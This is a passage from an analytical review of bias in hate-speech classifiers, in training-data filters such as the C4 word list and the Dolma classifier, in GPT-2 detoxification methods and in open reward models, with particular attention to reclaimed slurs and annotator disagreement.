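Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, a set of test sentences for models that detect hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and turned the weaknesses they found into 29 tests with 3,728 sentences. Eleven of the tests contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers kept only those that at least four labelled as intended.

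They tested four systems. Two were copies of BERT, one trained on 24,783 tweets from a 2017 collection by Davidson and others, and one on 99,996 tweets from a 2018 collection by Founta and others. The third was Perspective, using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. The fourth was SiftNinja, a commercial filter from the company Two Hat. This is how often each system was right on the tests that matter most here:

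| Test | Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful use of a slur | 144 | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Neutral statement with a group name | 126 | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Positive statement with a group name | 189 | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Harmless swearing | 100 | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
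| All hateful sentences | 2,563 | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

SiftNinja got every group name right because it flagged very little. It missed 91% of the hateful sentences but flagged 66 of the 81 reclaimed slurs.

All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. Perspective flagged 72% of the reclaimed uses and 66% of the hateful ones (our calculation). The comparison isn't exact, because the hateful sentences presumably include slurs against other groups, some of which the systems may not have recognized. But it's hard to see how a system that understood the sentences could produce this result. Recognizing the reclaimed use in "I'm the freshest n-word in the room" doesn't require any knowledge of the author's profile.

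With swear words, by contrast, the two BERT models and Perspective caught between 73% and 100% of the hateful sentences and almost never flagged the harmless ones. They had presumably seen plenty of harmless swearing in training, so the difference fits the usual explanation.

In December 2020, more than two years after Jigsaw began correcting its training data, Perspective also wrongly flagged 46% of positive statements such as "I love [group]". It did much better on neutral statements such as "I live with two [group]". One possible reason is that the harmless text Jigsaw added resembled the Wikipedia passages from the 2018 study, since encyclopedia articles describe groups but rarely express affection for them.

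The results for reclaimed slurs look different when split by word. These are the numbers of correct answers. We worked some of them out from the published percentages:

| Reclaimed slur | Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f-word, short and long forms | 32 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| queer | 15 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
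| b-word | 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 15 |

Most cells are at or near zero or the maximum, as they would be if each system always classified a given word the same way. The two BERT models have the same design, so the difference between 17 and 0 correct answers for the n-word must come mainly from the training tweets. Davidson's collection has separate labels for "hateful" and "offensive" tweets, and Röttger and colleagues merged the offensive tweets with the harmless ones. If the original annotators had marked most tweets containing the n-word as merely offensive, the model trained on it would have learned to classify the word as not hateful. It would then label reclaimed uses correctly without recognising them as reclaimed, and it would probably miss hateful uses too.

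Röttger and colleagues suggest training models on more sentences with reclaimed slurs. That could help where the text contains clues that the slur is reclaimed. Their tests contain only such cases, because they left out sentences that people don't broadly agree are hateful or not, and sentences that depend on context outside the text.

### What annotators assume about the speaker

Annotators often have to judge real posts without that context, so they may make assumptions about who is speaking. Sap and colleagues tested this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) by asking people whether tweets were offensive and telling some of them that a tweet was probably in African American English. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call such a tweet offensive.

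The tweets were the same, so the difference came from the information about the speaker. Most annotators of training data aren't given this information. If they read a Black writer's tweet as though anyone might have written it, they will label some friendly uses of the n-word as abuse, and a classifier trained on their labels will do the same.

Chance and colleagues cite earlier findings that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, and that models trained on the same texts perform differently depending on the annotators' age, education and first language. The standard remedy is to recruit annotators from the group that a slur targets, who are assumed to know how their community uses the word. Chance and colleagues tested that assumption.

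### Three hundred posts and their communities

They collected about 12,000 posts from X, formerly Twitter, that contained the f-word, the n-word or the b-word, and added examples from existing data sets. For each slur, they then chose 100 texts that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, had rated as either highly toxic or not toxic. Leaving out texts with intermediate scores should, if anything, make it easier for people to agree.

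The annotators came through three networks for AI researchers: Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Each person chose one slur that their own community had reclaimed and judged all 100 posts containing it, for a $45 gift card. Six people completed the task for the f-word, six for the n-word and nine for the b-word. They saw only the text, and answered these questions:

1. If the author belongs to the group, is the slur reclaimed as an expression of pride, reclaimed as a sign of camaraderie, or neither?
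2. Without assuming anything about the author, is this use derogatory?
3. At whom is the slur directed?
4. What is the main context, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the slur itself? (An optional further question asked for a secondary context.)
5. If the author belongs to the group, should a moderation model report the post as hate speech?
6. Should it do so if the author is an outsider?

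We calculated the percentages below from the published counts, leaving out blank answers. The lower rows give Krippendorff's alpha for each question.

| | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Derogatory" | 57% | 68% | 46% |
| "Report", author in the group | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| "Report", author an outsider | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Alpha, type of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Alpha, derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
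| Alpha, report if in the group | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Alpha, report if an outsider | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators' judgments depended heavily on who they assumed had written a post. For the n-word, they wanted to report 24% of the posts if a Black person had written them and 54% of the same posts if not. A model given only the text can't reproduce both figures. If half the authors were Black, its best average score would be about 0.39, which is too high for posts by Black authors and too low for the rest. The gap for the b-word was smaller, about 16 percentage points, perhaps because people of all genders now use that word in everyday speech.

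Even when the annotators knew which kind of author to assume, they agreed only slightly more than if they had labelled the posts at random. On the type of reclamation, they all gave the same answer for only 3% to 7% of the posts, and that answer was almost always "neither". When Chance and colleagues merged the two types into one, the annotators were still unanimous on only 11% to 13% of the posts.

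The value of −0.06 for the n-word is the most surprising, since one might expect Black annotators to agree about outsiders who use it. Alpha compares the disagreement between annotators of the same post, $D_o$, with the disagreement between answers picked at random from all posts, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose that three of six annotators would report every outsider who uses the n-word, and the other three would report none of them. Of the 15 possible pairs of annotators, 9 then disagree about every such post, so $D_o$ is 0.6. Half of all the answers are "yes", so $D_e$ is about 0.5, and alpha is −0.2 (our own arithmetic). Yet each annotator follows a consistent rule. A low alpha may therefore reflect firm but different views about who may say the word, rather than careless answers.

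Interviews with seven of the annotators support this reading. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and thought it belonged to gay men who aren't trans. One of the Black interviewees distinguished the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which people more often reclaim, from the form ending in "-er", which more strongly signals malice. An interviewee who had judged posts with the b-word said it was used more openly to attack women in several countries outside the United States.

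Not all of the disagreement was about values. Some posts used the f-word in its British sense of "cigarette", or the b-word for an actual dog. The annotators were untrained, some spoke English as a second language, and the b-word group left about 12% of the answers blank. With six to nine people per word, all from AI networks, the study can't show how common each view is among Black people, women or LGBTQ people. It is better evidence that a few annotators don't represent their whole community, because a small group with similar education is less likely to disagree.

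### Perspective and the annotators

Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's identity-attack score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. This is the average gap between the two, where 0 would be a perfect match:

| Assumed author | f-word | b-word | n-word | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Outsider | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

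Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. Its scores were close to the annotators' views on outsiders using the word and far from their views on Black authors using it, so Chance and colleagues conclude that the tool in effect treats the author as an outsider.

This is a fair description of how high the scores are, but the gap of 0.14 doesn't mean that Perspective could distinguish the posts an outsider shouldn't write from the rest. The annotators' verdicts on outsiders varied from post to post no more than chance would produce. By our rough estimate, a tool that ignored everything except the n-word and gave every post a score of 0.54 would therefore have had an average gap of about 0.15, close to Perspective's.

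Some of the largest gaps between Perspective's scores and the annotators' have simple explanations. Perspective scored a post far higher than the annotators did when it used the British word for cigarettes to describe smoking 20 at once, when it paraphrased a rapper's lyrics, and when its writer called herself "a big black b-word" and loved it. But annotators were much more likely than Perspective to flag posts that used the b-word to insult a particular woman. Perspective might have been wrong about these posts, or the difference might come from the questions, because an insult to one person needn't be an attack on her identity.

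### False positives in a divided community

Counting false positives requires knowing which texts are harmless. Suppose two of six Black annotators would report a post containing the n-word even if a Black person had written it. Flagging the post is a mistake if the majority decides, but correct if one objection is enough to count the post as harmful.

The choice of rule greatly affects the totals. From the published rates for Black authors, we roughly estimate that two thirds of the n-word posts would count as hateful if one objection were enough, but only between a tenth and a quarter if the majority decided, depending on how ties count. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's output with the annotators' verdicts under both rules, on a scale where 0 means the two distributions are identical. With the same tool and the same posts, the distance for the n-word and a Black author was 0.27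 when one objection was enough and 0.74 when the majority decided.

Neither rule is obviously right, because a majority can outvote the people a word hurts most, and a single objector can silence everyone else. The trans interviewee wondered whether removing a post to spare one person was worth the harm to others who use the word, and had no answer. The interviewee also had reason to worry about wrongful removal, having lost a Facebook Marketplace account and blamed the word "trans" in its biography.

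One alternative is to train models to predict what share of a community would object to a post, instead of giving it a single label. Platforms could then let users set their own limits on what they see, so the community wouldn't have to agree on whether a post is hateful. This works less well for slurs than for rudeness in general. In an earlier study that Chance and colleagues discuss, a participant pointed out that a switch for hiding the n-word is a particular problem for African American users, because it would also hide reclaimed uses. User-set limits also leave individuals to protect themselves from abuse that a platform might otherwise remove.

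The term "false positive" still makes sense for many errors. A post that uses the f-slur to mean a cigarette is harmless regardless of who may reclaim the word, and annotators agreed almost unanimously about HateCheck's sentences. For posts that divide a community, a false positive rate means little unless the researchers also report whose judgement they used, how they combined the votes and what they assumed about each post's author.

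### A contest to detect reclamation

Most of this research concerns English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten more languages, dropped reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. The largest attempt to go beyond English is MultiPRIDE, a contest held in early 2026 as part of EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Nineteen teams built systems to decide whether a post uses an LGBTQ-related term in a reclaimed way. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) describe the data and results in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*.

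The organisers gathered 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022, and 165 native speakers annotated them, with five annotators per post. The organisers tried to balance each group of five by gender and by whether the annotators were LGBTQ themselves. The contest set each label by majority vote, which is one of the disputed rules.

Teams competed on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "reclaimed" and "not reclaimed". The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (of the posts given the label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the posts that should have the label, the share that were given it). The baseline in the table is a BERT-type model that the organisers trained.

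| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share labelled reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Baseline, text only | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
| Best score, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Baseline, with biography | 0.898 | 0.697 | – |
| Best score, with biography | 0.902 | 0.738 | – |

The English scores look better than they are, because a system that never called anything reclaimed would still get about 0.48 (our arithmetic). *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports a score of 0.620, close to the winning score. By our calculation, its system found 19 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test set and wrongly called another 45 posts reclaimed. The winning English system used a commercial language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, with a database of reclaimed terms.

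Scores were highest where the annotators agreed most, which suggests that disagreement limits what a model can learn. With only three languages, other explanations are possible. Italian also had the most reclaimed examples, and certain words in its posts often indicated the correct label. The organisers counted 61 uses of a respelled version of the Italian equivalent of the f-word, all in reclaimed posts. "Trans" appeared in 451 posts that weren't reclaimed and in only 5 that were. Researchers hoped to stop models from relying on such words, but a system could score well by memorising them.

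The "not reclaimed" label also covers neutral mentions of words such as "trans" and "gay", so it doesn't mean that a post is hateful. A system that does well in the contest can distinguish reclaimed uses from everything else, but it may be no better at distinguishing friendly posts from abuse. The organisers selected posts partly for words such as "pride" and "rainbow", and they warn that systems may rely on those words instead of recognising the writer's intent.

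### Guessing who the author is

Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on the speaker, so the organisers let teams use authors' profile biographies in Italian and Spanish, expecting them to help. In 24 pairs of runs with and without biographies, including the organisers' baseline, the score was higher with biographies in 9 and lower in 15. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss 0.15. Two teams blamed the biographies. One found that many were generic, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", and the other found that they diluted the clues in the posts.

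In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried to infer whether each tweet's author had ties to the LGBTQ community. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label whether each tweet and its author's biography suggested membership or solidarity. It labelled about 40% of the authors positive. The researchers trained a BERT-type model to predict these labels, then combined it with a second model trained to detect reclaimed slurs. The combined system could weight the two models differently for each post.

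Using guesses about users' identities didn't help. On the data that Tedeschini and Fasulo held back for development, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while an ordinary model given the same tweets and biographies scored 0.90 and 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant. Nobody had asked the people who wrote the tweets how they identify, and accurate information might be more useful than guesses.

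The guesses also carry risks. The first model matched DeepSeek's judgements for only 75% of the Italian authors and 79% of the Spanish ones, and DeepSeek can be wrong too. If 10% of a platform's users were LGBTQ and a model classified 78% of LGBTQ users and 78% of other users correctly, only 28% of the users it labelled LGBTQ would be LGBTQ (our own arithmetic). Correct guesses may be more dangerous than wrong ones, because they create a record of people's sexuality or gender identity that a hacker, an employer or a hostile government could misuse.

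Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. They used the labels only to train the model and published no results about individual users. That protects the people in the experiment, but a platform that ran the system would still scan every author's biography for signs of identity. Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities altogether, because it supports surveillance.

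The case for inferring users' identity is currently weak, even without the privacy objection. Inferring it produced no measurable gain in MultiPRIDE, and the IYKYK annotators still disagreed when the researchers told them which group to assume. Letting users state their identity voluntarily for moderation would be less intrusive. Some members of the group would reasonably refuse, and some abusive outsiders would lie, so a platform would still need people to review disputed posts.

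## Classifiers that filter training data and detoxify language models

A moderator can restore a post that a classifier flagged by mistake, but the mistake is harder to undo when developers use the classifier to build a language model. Before pretraining, they delete documents that a word list or classifier marks as harmful, so the model never learns from them. After pretraining, they can detoxify the model by steering it away from text that a classifier scores as toxic.

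Filtering shrinks a group's share of the training text even if the filter makes no errors. Suppose that a share $s$ of documents mention a group, and that a filter deletes a share $r_g$ of those documents and a share $r$ of all documents. The group's new share is

$$s' = s\,\frac{1 - r_g}{1 - r}$$

In Civil Comments, 28% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Deleting every toxic comment and nothing else would cut the share of comments that mention gay or lesbian people by about 22% (our own arithmetic). False positives would cut it further.

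### What a word list removed from C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built to train a language model called T5. They started with an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One cleaning step deleted every page that contained any entry on a "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's creators wrote it to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex", "porn", the f-word and the often reclaimed "-a" form of the n-word.

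A word list is a crude classifier that flags a page for containing a single listed word, regardless of the rest of the text. Its errors come from the choice of words and from ignoring context. The usual explanation, unbalanced training examples, doesn't apply because the list wasn't trained on examples.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word-list filter. The filter removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, reducing the corpus from 395 to 365 million documents and from 198 to 156 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). By our arithmetic, the deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

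The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care. Of the 22 identity terms they searched for, the words for sexual orientations had the strongest association with deletion. In a sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. The list's users would therefore have wanted most of the deletions in this sample. But some of the pages were about same-sex marriage, and the filter may have deleted them just for the "sex" in "same-sex".

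The list also deleted 42% of the documents that an automatic tool classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks because the tool often mislabels other text as African American English. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of the dialect to check texts from C4 that the same tool had assigned to it. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the tool gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names.

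### Harmless queer slang

Newer filters often use a trained classifier. The Allen Institute for AI filtered Dolma, its open training corpus, with a classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for a contest. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) tested this classifier on 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. One of the researchers labelled most of the examples, and 33 volunteers checked a sample.

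At a threshold of 0.5, the Dolma classifier had a false positive rate of 7.81%. For a version of HateBERT, a BERT model adapted to abusive language, the rate was 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, but some other expressions scored about as high, including "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly), "drag family" and an adjective meaning "very good" formed from the c-word. Among the communities compared, gay men's slang got the highest scores from the Dolma classifier, and bisexual women's got the highest from HateBERT.

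The Dolma classifier's lower rate doesn't mean that it understands the slang better. Veloso and colleagues also tested four classifiers on 395 harmful and 395 harmless examples. We calculated the last column from the published precision and recall:

| Classifier | Harmful examples caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 29% | 6% |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 55% | 12% |
| Detoxify | 55% | 13% |
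| ToxiGen HateBERT | 80% | 31% |

The Dolma classifier flagged few harmless examples mainly because it flagged little of anything.

### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways to detoxify GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. All four used the Civil Comments labels:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains the model further on comments labelled harmless, so that it forgets how to write toxic ones.
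- Plug and play language models (PPLM) use a toxicity classifier that reads the model's internal state. As the model writes, the method adjusts that state to make toxic text less likely.
- GeDi combines the model's probabilities for the next token with those of a smaller model trained on the labelled comments.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

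The researchers measured the side effects with perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives token $x_i$ the probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 62 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely tokens. Output filtering leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the researchers reported perplexity only for the other three methods. The multiples in brackets compare each result with the original GPT-2 (mostly our own arithmetic):

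| Tweets | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White-aligned English | 70 | 222 (3.2×) | 160 (2.3×) | 202 (2.9×) |
| Harmless, White-aligned English | 62 | 156 (2.5×) | 133 (2.1×) | 95 (1.5×) |
| Harmless, African American English | 193 | 540 (2.8×) | 425 (2.2×) | 328 (1.7×) |
| Harmless, mentioning a minority | 129 | 425 (3.3×) | 555 (4.3×) | 384 (3.0×) |

PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority, such as gay people or Muslims, and by a factor of 2.1 on the comparison tweets. All three methods raised perplexity at least as much on these harmless tweets as on the toxic tweets that they were meant to make less likely.

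The comparison is less reliable for the tweets about minorities, because they were a separate collection that may differ from the others in topic and style, and there was no set of tweets about majority groups. The tweets in African American English were better matched, since each had an equivalent in White-aligned English, and the extra damage was much smaller for them.

Stronger detoxification widened the gaps in perplexity. Without GeDi, perplexity was 3.1 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and at the strongest GeDi setting shown, it was 384.5 times as high. Xu and colleagues report the same trend for tweets mentioning minorities and for the other detoxification methods.

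They attribute the bias to correlations between toxicity and minority language in the training comments. That is plausible, since several methods that used the same labels produced the same bias. But they didn't repeat the experiment with balanced comments, as Dixon and colleagues had done for classifiers, so they didn't test the explanation directly.

### Training on filtered pages

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar effect when they filtered the data before training. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

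Filtering raised the models' loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on every group of text compared, but more for sentences about actresses than about actors, and more for African American English than for White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups, loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the model trained without filtering had predicted best. The study had no control model trained on a random 22% of the documents, so some of the rise at the strictest threshold may come from having less data, which could affect rarer subjects more.

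They also had the models continue short prompts and scored the results with Perspective. Of the outputs that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay" for the unfiltered model and 30.2% for the most strictly filtered one. The odds that a flagged output contained "gay" rose about tenfold (our arithmetic), so filtering must have reduced the other flagged outputs far more than those with "gay". The filtered model didn't necessarily write about gay people more often. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. A developer who kept trying to lower the Perspective score at this point would be partly training the model to avoid the word "gay".

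Loss can also miss serious damage. Suppose a system checks each finished text and lets a flagged one through only with probability $\epsilon$. Welbl and colleagues prove that this raises the loss per token by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

for a text of $n$ tokens. If the filter flags every text about actresses and lets through one in 100 million, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.18, which corresponds to a 20% increase in perplexity (our own arithmetic). The system would almost never write about actresses, yet its perplexity would look nearly normal. A large gap between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

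### Filters in 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments were much smaller than today's, and developers now rely more on reward models to shape what a model writes. Filtering remains common, but outsiders can examine less of it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent ones give few details about filtering. They found no mention of a filter for harmful pretraining text in the reports on Claude and DeepSeek-V3, for example. Evidence about current filters therefore comes mainly from open ones.

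Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each would remove. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while the Dolma classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Pornography explains part of the gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or links popular on Reddit, removed between 11% and 45% of mentions and affected men more.

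A later audit looked at identity terms themselves. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, report these flag rates:

| Filter | Transgender mentions | Cisgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The C4 list flagged transgender mentions far more often than cisgender ones, while the Dolma classifier flagged them slightly less often. The researchers describe the sample as sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text. (That description can't be quite right, since the four cisgender rates add up to only 77% and should total at least 100%.) This selection also distorts the comparison between groups. If the other filters rarely flag a group,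 the word list's share of that group's flagged sentences will be high, even if the list removes few of the sentences that mention the group.

Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. That suggests heavy over-filtering, but the researchers deliberately included in the sample many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

Toxicity classifiers may not be the main reason that current models handle queer slang badly. Veloso and colleagues compared each slang term's toxicity and quality scores with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted text containing the term. Toxicity scores had no significant correlation with the model's performance, but terms with lower quality scores were harder for the model to predict. This correlation doesn't prove that quality filters cause the problem, because informal text may be harder to predict with or without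 a filter.

The counts in *Data Caricatures* suggest that quality filters also remove African American English. A tool for detecting the dialect assigned it to 0.03% of documents in the web corpus FineWeb, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English. Some newer corpora include C4, so its earlier deletions can persist in them.

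### Poor predictions and prejudice

The 2021 experiments show that filtering and detoxification made language models worse at predicting text by or about certain groups, but they don't show that the models came to treat those groups as bad. When a filter deletes a page, the training data contains no record of the page or of why it was deleted. A model could still become more hostile to a group if the filter removed friendly pages and left hostile ones that contain no listed words, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Welbl and colleagues tested for this.

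Veloso and colleagues measured how well models trained on 25 different mixes of data predicted queer slang, and how strongly each model favoured stereotypes about queer people. The models that were worse at predicting the slang tended to show less stereotyping (correlation −0.34, 95% confidence interval −0.67 to 0.07). The interval includes zero, so there may be no real relationship, but the result does not support the idea that models that handle a group's language badly also stereotype the group more.

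The researchers then trained a small model further on their harmless examples. It got better at predicting queer slang, and its stereotyping score fell for every community they tested. They tried five learning rates and reported results for the one that did best on these two measures, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

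## Ten open reward models scored on every word they know

A reward model can learn to penalize a word if responses containing it usually lose. In 2025, to check whether real reward models penalize group names, Christian and colleagues had ten of them score every possible one-word answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In two of the models, "blacks" and "homosexuals" ranked close to the very bottom.

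### A quarter of a million answers

A reward model processes text as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Models based on Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Llama 3 have about 128,000. Many tokens are whole words, but others are emoji, parts of words or scraps of code. Some words appear several times, because "love", "Love" and "LOVE" are separate tokens.

The researchers gave the model the question with each token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, then sorted the tokens by score. Testing every token finds extreme scores that nobody would think to look for. The method is impractical for longer answers, since a Gemma model has about 66 billion possible two-token answers (our own arithmetic).

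The researchers chose the ten models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, in January 2025. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma and six on Llama. No major AI company had openly released a reward model at the time, so the results may not apply to those used to train commercial chatbots.

The models mostly gave high scores to answers like "love", "freedom" and "happiness". They scored most tokens low and a few much higher, so a large difference in rank at the low end can correspond to a small difference in score.

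### "Blacks" and "homosexuals"

The clearest examples come from two small models by the same developer. Christian and colleagues give these scores (we worked out the positions from their lists):

| | Gemma model (2 billion parameters) | Llama model (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 4.59 ("LOVE") | 3.36 ("freedom") |
| Average score | −5.28 | −6.78 |
| Identity term | −9.25 ("blacks") | −11.31 ("homosexuals") |
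| Position from the bottom | 22nd, tied | 2nd |
| Lowest score | −9.63 | −11.44 |

(The averages cover only the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share.)

In the Gemma model, the words ranked near "blacks" included "killers", "massacres", "Hitler" and several slurs. An outdated word for Black people tied for the lowest score. In the Llama model, 18 of the 22 lowest tokens were fragments of code, and the other four were "homosexuals", "homosexual", "jihadists" and "raping". Only a programming command, ".assertFalse", scored lower than "homosexuals".

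The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into predictions of which answer an annotator would prefer. The Gemma model's average token scores 3.97 points above "blacks", so the model predicts that an annotator would prefer an answer with the average score about 98% of the time. But "blacks" scores only 0.375 points above the lowest-scoring answer, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick "blacks" over that answer 59% of the time (our own arithmetic). The exact order of the lowest scores therefore means little, but the gap between "blacks" and the average is large.

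Christian and colleagues suggest that the violent words at the bottom of the Gemma model's list reflect training for harmlessness, and the code at the bottom of the Llama model's list reflects training for helpfulness. That explanation looks doubtful, because they noted in a 2026 follow-up that both models learned from the same preference data. Some of the contrast comes from differences between the models' vocabularies. "Homosexuals" is missing from the lists of shared tokens, so Gemma models apparently have no single token for it.

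The appendix lists the 20 lowest-scoring tokens for each of the ten models. By our count, seven of these lists contain no plain name of an ethnic group, a religion or a sexual orientation, although some contain slurs. The tokens in those seven lists are mostly about violence, sex and drugs, or are code and foreign words. The other three lists belong to the two models in the table and a Llama model, whose list includes the fragment "Lesb" along with "Democrats" and "Republicans". The examples in the main text are therefore among the most striking available. But 20 tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary, and a group name could score badly without being among them.

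### What internet users ranked higher

To compare the models with people, the researchers used data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks which they rank higher. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which were designed for chess players. The data covered 7,530 items and about 1.8 million votes from 12,515 users. The researchers had the ten models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

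| Item | Rank among users | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

By our own arithmetic, an average of 6,591 means that at most two of the ten models can have put "Black people" in the top half of the list. This is the study's best evidence that the low scores aren't limited to one or two models. The phrase's low average also shows that the problem isn't just the form of the word. Annotators might reasonably dislike "Blacks" and "homosexuals", which many people now find dated or rude, but "Black people" is an ordinary, respectful phrase.

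The human data in the comparison are weaker. EloEverything's users chose to take part, had no particular reason to answer honestly and may not represent the general population. Christian and colleagues had no data on individual users, so they couldn't check or correct for this. Some items had thousands of votes and others as few as six.

The human task also differs from the reward model's. A person choosing between "Black people" and "Sliced bread" may feel that people obviously matter more than bread. A reward model estimates whether a phrase is a good reply to a question, and "Black people" is a strange reply to this question, even from someone who admires Black people.

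Users and models agreed only modestly overall, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.29. At that level, a model orders about 65% of pairs the same way users do, compared with 50% by chance. Among the 100 items that users ranked lowest, the figure was only about 54% (both percentages are our conversions and ignore ties). Users ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it far higher. Even a large gap for a single item is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the models ranked similar items. The discussion of the results mentions no other ethnic group, so we can't tell whether "White people" would have fared any better.

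The researchers plotted ten items that users ranked far higher than the models did. Nine were sexual acts, body parts or other sexual topics, and the tenth was "Black people". The models probably learned to avoid sexual topics because sexual responses often lose in preference data, rather than learning that sex is evil. Something similar probably happened with the name of a group.

### Longer answers

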